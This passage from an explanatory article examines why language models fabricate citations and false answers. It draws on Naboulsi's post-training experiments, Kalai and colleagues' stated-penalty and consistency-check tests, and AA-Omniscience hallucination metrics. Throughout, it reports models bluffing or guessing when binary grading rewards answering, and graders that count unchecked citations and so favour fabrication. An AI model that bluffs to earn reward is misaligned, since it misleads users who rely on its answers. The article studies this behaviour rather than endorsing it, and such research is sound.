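Naboulsi included the obscure questions to distinguish fabrication caused by memory failure from fabrication caused by incentives. He reasoned that a model that fabricates only because it can't recall a source should respond to obscure and unanswerable questions in the same way, since it can't supply a real citation for either. If the model has an incentive to fabricate, its responses should differ, because the honest answers to the two kinds of question differ. He predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most steeply on obscure questions, where he thought the incentive would be strongest.

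On obscure questions, the estimated fabrication rate rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in the final releases, but it rose about as steeply on well-known works. With each stage of post-training, the odds of fabrication grew 1.09 times as fast on obscure questions as on known ones (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21). In a larger set of fifteen checkpoints, the ratio was 0.93 (0.86 to 1.01). Naboulsi had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size he had registered with the smaller set, and an 83% chance with the larger one, so the second result is better evidence that the predicted concentration on obscure questions is absent.

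This is evidence against the idea that models learned to fabricate specifically when a real source is hard to find, but not against a general habit of answering. If g rises on every kind of question, false answers will rise wherever the model lacks some of the facts. Kalai and colleagues' argument about binary grading requires only this general habit.

The contrast between obscure and unanswerable questions also doesn't separate the explanations as cleanly as Naboulsi intended. If nobody checks citations, a fake earns the same credit on both kinds of question. If a grader does check, a guess has a small chance of being right only when the work exists. But a model can respond to that difference only if it can tell which works exist, which depends on memory. An incentive to guess could therefore produce the same behavior on both kinds of question, which is also what Naboulsi expected from a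 memory failure.

Given only the question, the models fabricated more often on unanswerable questions (55% of responses) than on obscure ones (29%). They may have recalled some of the obscure works. Naboulsi also mentions that post-trained models sometimes restate the premise of an unanswerable question, so some fake citations may repeat details from the question.

### Permission to be uncertain

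We learn more from the prompts than from the question types. This table shows the raw share of responses with a fake citation, pooled across base and post-trained models.

| Question type | Question alone | Citations requested | Long answer requested | Uncertainty invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 16.2% | 44.9% | 13.8% | 11.4% |
| Obscure | 29.4% | 50.9% | 30.3% | 8.2% |
| Unanswerable | 55.0% | 60.8% | 68.1% | 13.9% |

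Inviting uncertainty cut fabrication by about three quarters on unanswerable questions, by slightly less on obscure ones, and by 29% on known ones. The models reduced it most where they were least likely to know a real source. (Naboulsi's commentary puts the largest drop on obscure questions, but his own figures put it on unanswerable ones.)

The prompt made models cite less in general, but it reduced fake citations more sharply. Over all questions, the share of responses with a fake citation fell by two thirds, from about 33% to 11%. The share that cited sources without any detected fakes fell by about two fifths, from about 34% to 21%. The models therefore had at least some usable sign of which citations were doubtful, and the drop in fakes doesn't seem to reflect only general caution. This supports the view that many of the fakes were bluffs rather than sincere errors. However, Naboulsi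 didn't check whether responses without citations contained other false statements.

The request for citations had its largest effect on known questions, where fabrication rose by 29 points. A model that can recall one suitable source may still have to invent another when asked for two. A response counts as fabricated if it contains a single fake, so asking for more citations raises the rate almost automatically. With fifteen checkpoints, the request raised the odds of fabrication 6.75 times as much in post-trained models as in base ones. When Naboulsi held the number of citations fixed, the ratio fell to 2.28. He warns that this doesn't cleanly separate the effect of citation count from the rest of the request's effect, because the request changes how many citations a model gives.

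### Signs of a fake citation, and what a careless grader would prefer

Naboulsi also looked for a sign of fabrication inside the final version of Tülu 3 8B. A probe he trained to separate true statements from false ones had an AUROC of 0.95 on new statements but 0.43 on the model's citations, no better than chance. A probe trained on citations scored 0.89 on citations from other questions. This matches the earlier finding that signs of error transfer poorly between tasks.

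A rough measure of question difficulty could barely separate real citations from fake ones, so the second probe was probably not just detecting hard questions. But the probe used the model's activity over the words of the citation, so it may have picked up the typical wording of invented references. The result also doesn't show that the model could use this information before writing the citation. Naboulsi had to use a compressed copy of the small model because his computing power was limited, and he did not test the larger model he had planned to study.

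In his last experiment, Naboulsi built a preference model that scored responses only on the number of citations and how plausible they looked. It preferred OLMo's final release to the OLMo base model in 86% of pairs. Among pairs with equal numbers of citations, its preference for the final release was 52%, with most pairs tied. A grader that counts citations without checking them would therefore favor the model that fabricates more. But Naboulsi trained the preference model on base and post-trained responses from Tülu 3, not on people's ratings, so the result doesn't show that developers' reward models count citations this way.

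### Stating the penalty in the question

Naboulsi's prompts changed what the user asked for, while Kalai and colleagues changed the stated scoring. In the *Nature* paper, they gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, first without mentioning scoring and then with a sentence giving the credit for abstaining. The four credit levels were equivalent to error penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, so answering was worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeded 0%, 50%, 75% or 90%, respectively.

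They also tried a simple check for inconsistency. The model answers the question twice, independently, then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer; otherwise it abstains. The table shows the results without any stated scoring, as percentages of all questions. The false-answer columns are calculated from the published scores, since the score at a penalty of 1 is the share of right answers minus the share of false ones.

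| Model | Right | False | Right, with check | False, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The check removed about two thirds of the false answers from the first three models and about a third from Claude. Most of the false answers it removed varied between attempts, like DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays, so they don't look like corrupted memories that produce the same wrong answer each time. Claude abstained on about a third of the questions even without the check, so it may have already withheld many of its less consistent answers.

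The remaining 9 to 20 false answers per 100 questions are harder to attribute to bluffing, because the model gave two wrong answers that it judged to be the same. They may include the substitutions that Yang and colleagues' voting experiments suggest. Some could also be guesses that matched by chance, especially when a question has only a few plausible answers.

A stated penalty can reduce false answers without a second attempt. This table gives the average score per question at a penalty of 1.

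| Model | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Not stated, with check | Stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Grok's score rose by 0.20 when the question stated the penalty. If Grok gave no more right answers than before, its false answers must have fallen from 47 to at most 27 per 100 questions. For Grok and Claude, stating the penalty helped about as much as the consistency check, so both models could apparently detect much of the same uncertainty within a single response. Gemini gained little from the stated penalty, although the check showed that two thirds of its false answers were unstable.

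When the prompt instead told Claude never to abstain, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%. If it answered all the questions it had previously declined, it got roughly a quarter of them right, compared with 55% of those it had chosen to answer, so it had tended to abstain on questions it was more likely to get wrong.

### Why the models still lost points at high penalties

All four models abstained more as the penalty rose. But without the check, all four had negative average scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

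A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right. At a penalty of 9, it means that fewer than 90% were right. A well-calibrated model that followed the scoring would do better, because it would answer only when its confidence was above the threshold for that penalty, and so its accuracy would be above it too.

The answers that passed the consistency check suggest one reason. Suppose, for the results in the first of the two tables above, that each model had withheld every answer its second attempt contradicted.

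| Model | Score at penalty 3 | Score at penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.34 | −0.20 |
| GPT-5 | 0.00 | −0.84 |
| Grok 4 | −0.09 | −0.99 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.26 | −1.46 |

At a penalty of 9, all four would still lose points on wrong answers they repeat. These figures use answers given without a stated penalty, so they aren't forecasts of the real scores. They show that removing unstable guesses isn't enough when the penalty for errors is very high. The model would also need some sign of which repeated answers are wrong.

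The models' response to the penalties is hard to explain if all false answers are sincere. It fits the reward explanation's claim that models can answer fewer questions when guessing no longer improves their score, but it doesn't show that they were calculating their expected score. Kalai and colleagues' example wording for a penalty of 1 includes an explicit instruction to abstain below 50% confidence, so the models may simply have been following that instruction.

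The poor scores at high penalties fit either explanation. The models may never have learned to act on a stated penalty if they were trained mainly under binary grading, or they may assign high confidence to many of their wrong answers. Retraining can help distinguish these explanations, and in *TruthRL*, changing the reward made Llama more selective. But nobody has published results from the same test on the four large models after training them with stated penalties.

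### Similar accuracy, different numbers of false answers

Kalai and colleagues also retested the two small OpenAI models from the earlier worked example, this time telling both to make their best guess. OpenAI's first comparison had left open whether GPT-5-mini could have correctly answered any of the questions it declined.

| Model and prompt | Right | False | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
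| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

One added instruction raised GPT-5-mini's rate of false answers from 20.8% to 76.7%, almost exactly o4-mini's usual rate, without changing what the model knew. When both models guessed, their accuracy differed by less than 2 points, so nearly all of the original difference in false answers came from how often each model answered.

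GPT-5-mini had also chosen sensibly which questions to decline. The instruction made it answer about 62 more questions in every 100, and roughly 9% of those extra answers were right, close to the 10% assumed in the worked example. Without the instruction, 43% of its answers were right, so it was still answering too often for a penalty of 1, which would require at least a 50% chance of being right on each answer.

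The experiment doesn't show why o4-mini guesses. The model may have a usable internal signal of uncertainty that training led it to disregard, or it may be worse at detecting when its answers are likely to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues told it to guess, which it was already doing, but they don't report what it does when a question states a penalty for errors. OpenAI also changed much else between the two models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a change in reward.

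### Newer models on AA-Omniscience

A larger test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, extends the comparison to current models. It began with 6,000 questions that a language model wrote from academic and industry sources, covering 42 topics from law and health to software engineering. The main score adds points for right answers, subtracts points for false ones and gives nothing for abstentions, which corresponds to an error penalty of 1.

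Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It isn't the share of questions on which a model gives a false answer. It is the number of false answers divided by the number of all responses that aren't right, including partial answers and abstentions. If partial answers are rare, the earlier formula turns this into

g × (1 − p) / (1 − gp)

where g is the guessing frequency and p is the chance that a guess is right. With g at 0.5 and p at 0.1, the rate is 0.47. When guesses are rarely right, the hallucination rate is therefore close to g, and the share of facts the model recalls drops out altogether.

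A low rate on its own can be a sign of very little knowledge. The lowest rate on the first version of the test was 1%, from the small model MiniCPM5-1B, and a model that declined every question would score 0%. Kalai and colleagues point out in OpenAI's summary that ignorance can be easy to recognize. A model with no knowledge of Māori can say so when asked a question in Māori, while a model with a little knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

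Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, removed questions that had become too easy. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest main score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a main score of 46. Gemini's accuracy and Claude's hallucination rate can be calculated if the main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of false ones.

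| Model | Right | False | Abstained or partial | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

Claude answered more questions correctly than Gemini but also gave almost five times as many false answers. Better recall can't explain why Gemini gave fewer false answers, since Gemini was right less often. Gemini would give false answers to about 29% of questions if it kept its accuracy but had Claude's hallucination rate, and to about 4% if it kept its hallucination rate but had Claude's accuracy. The listed Claude result includes a fallback setting, so another model may have supplied some of the answers.

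Gemini 4 Argon, a related model, had a hallucination rate of 4% but didn't reach the top three on the main score, so its accuracy can't have been much above 48%. It gave very few false answers, but a user would often have to look elsewhere for the right answer.

A company's position on these measures can change quickly. When the test began, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that xAI's Grok 4 led on accuracy, while Anthropic's Claude models had notably low hallucination rates. By spring 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that a version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. On version 1.1 of the test, a Claude model leads on accuracy but has a calculated hallucination rate of 69%. The models and questions changed over this period, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that greater knowledge doesn't come with a fixed amount of guessing.

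Artificial Analysis now counts both measures in its overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index. According to Raschka's breakdown of version 5.0, accuracy on this test has a weight of 10% and the share of non-hallucinated responses has a weight of 5%. If the index adds the two weighted percentages directly, an extra guess by Gemini 4 Carbon would raise its position only if it had more than about a 58% chance of being right. Blind guessing would lower the model's position, which it would not do on most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues surveyed in 2025.

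Under this formula, a right answer can lower the score of a model that already guesses a lot. If Claude Fable 5.1 replaced an abstention with a right answer, its accuracy would rise, but so would its hallucination rate, because its false answers would make up a larger share of the questions it didn't get right. At these weights, the higher hallucination rate would lower its score slightly more than the higher accuracy would raise it.
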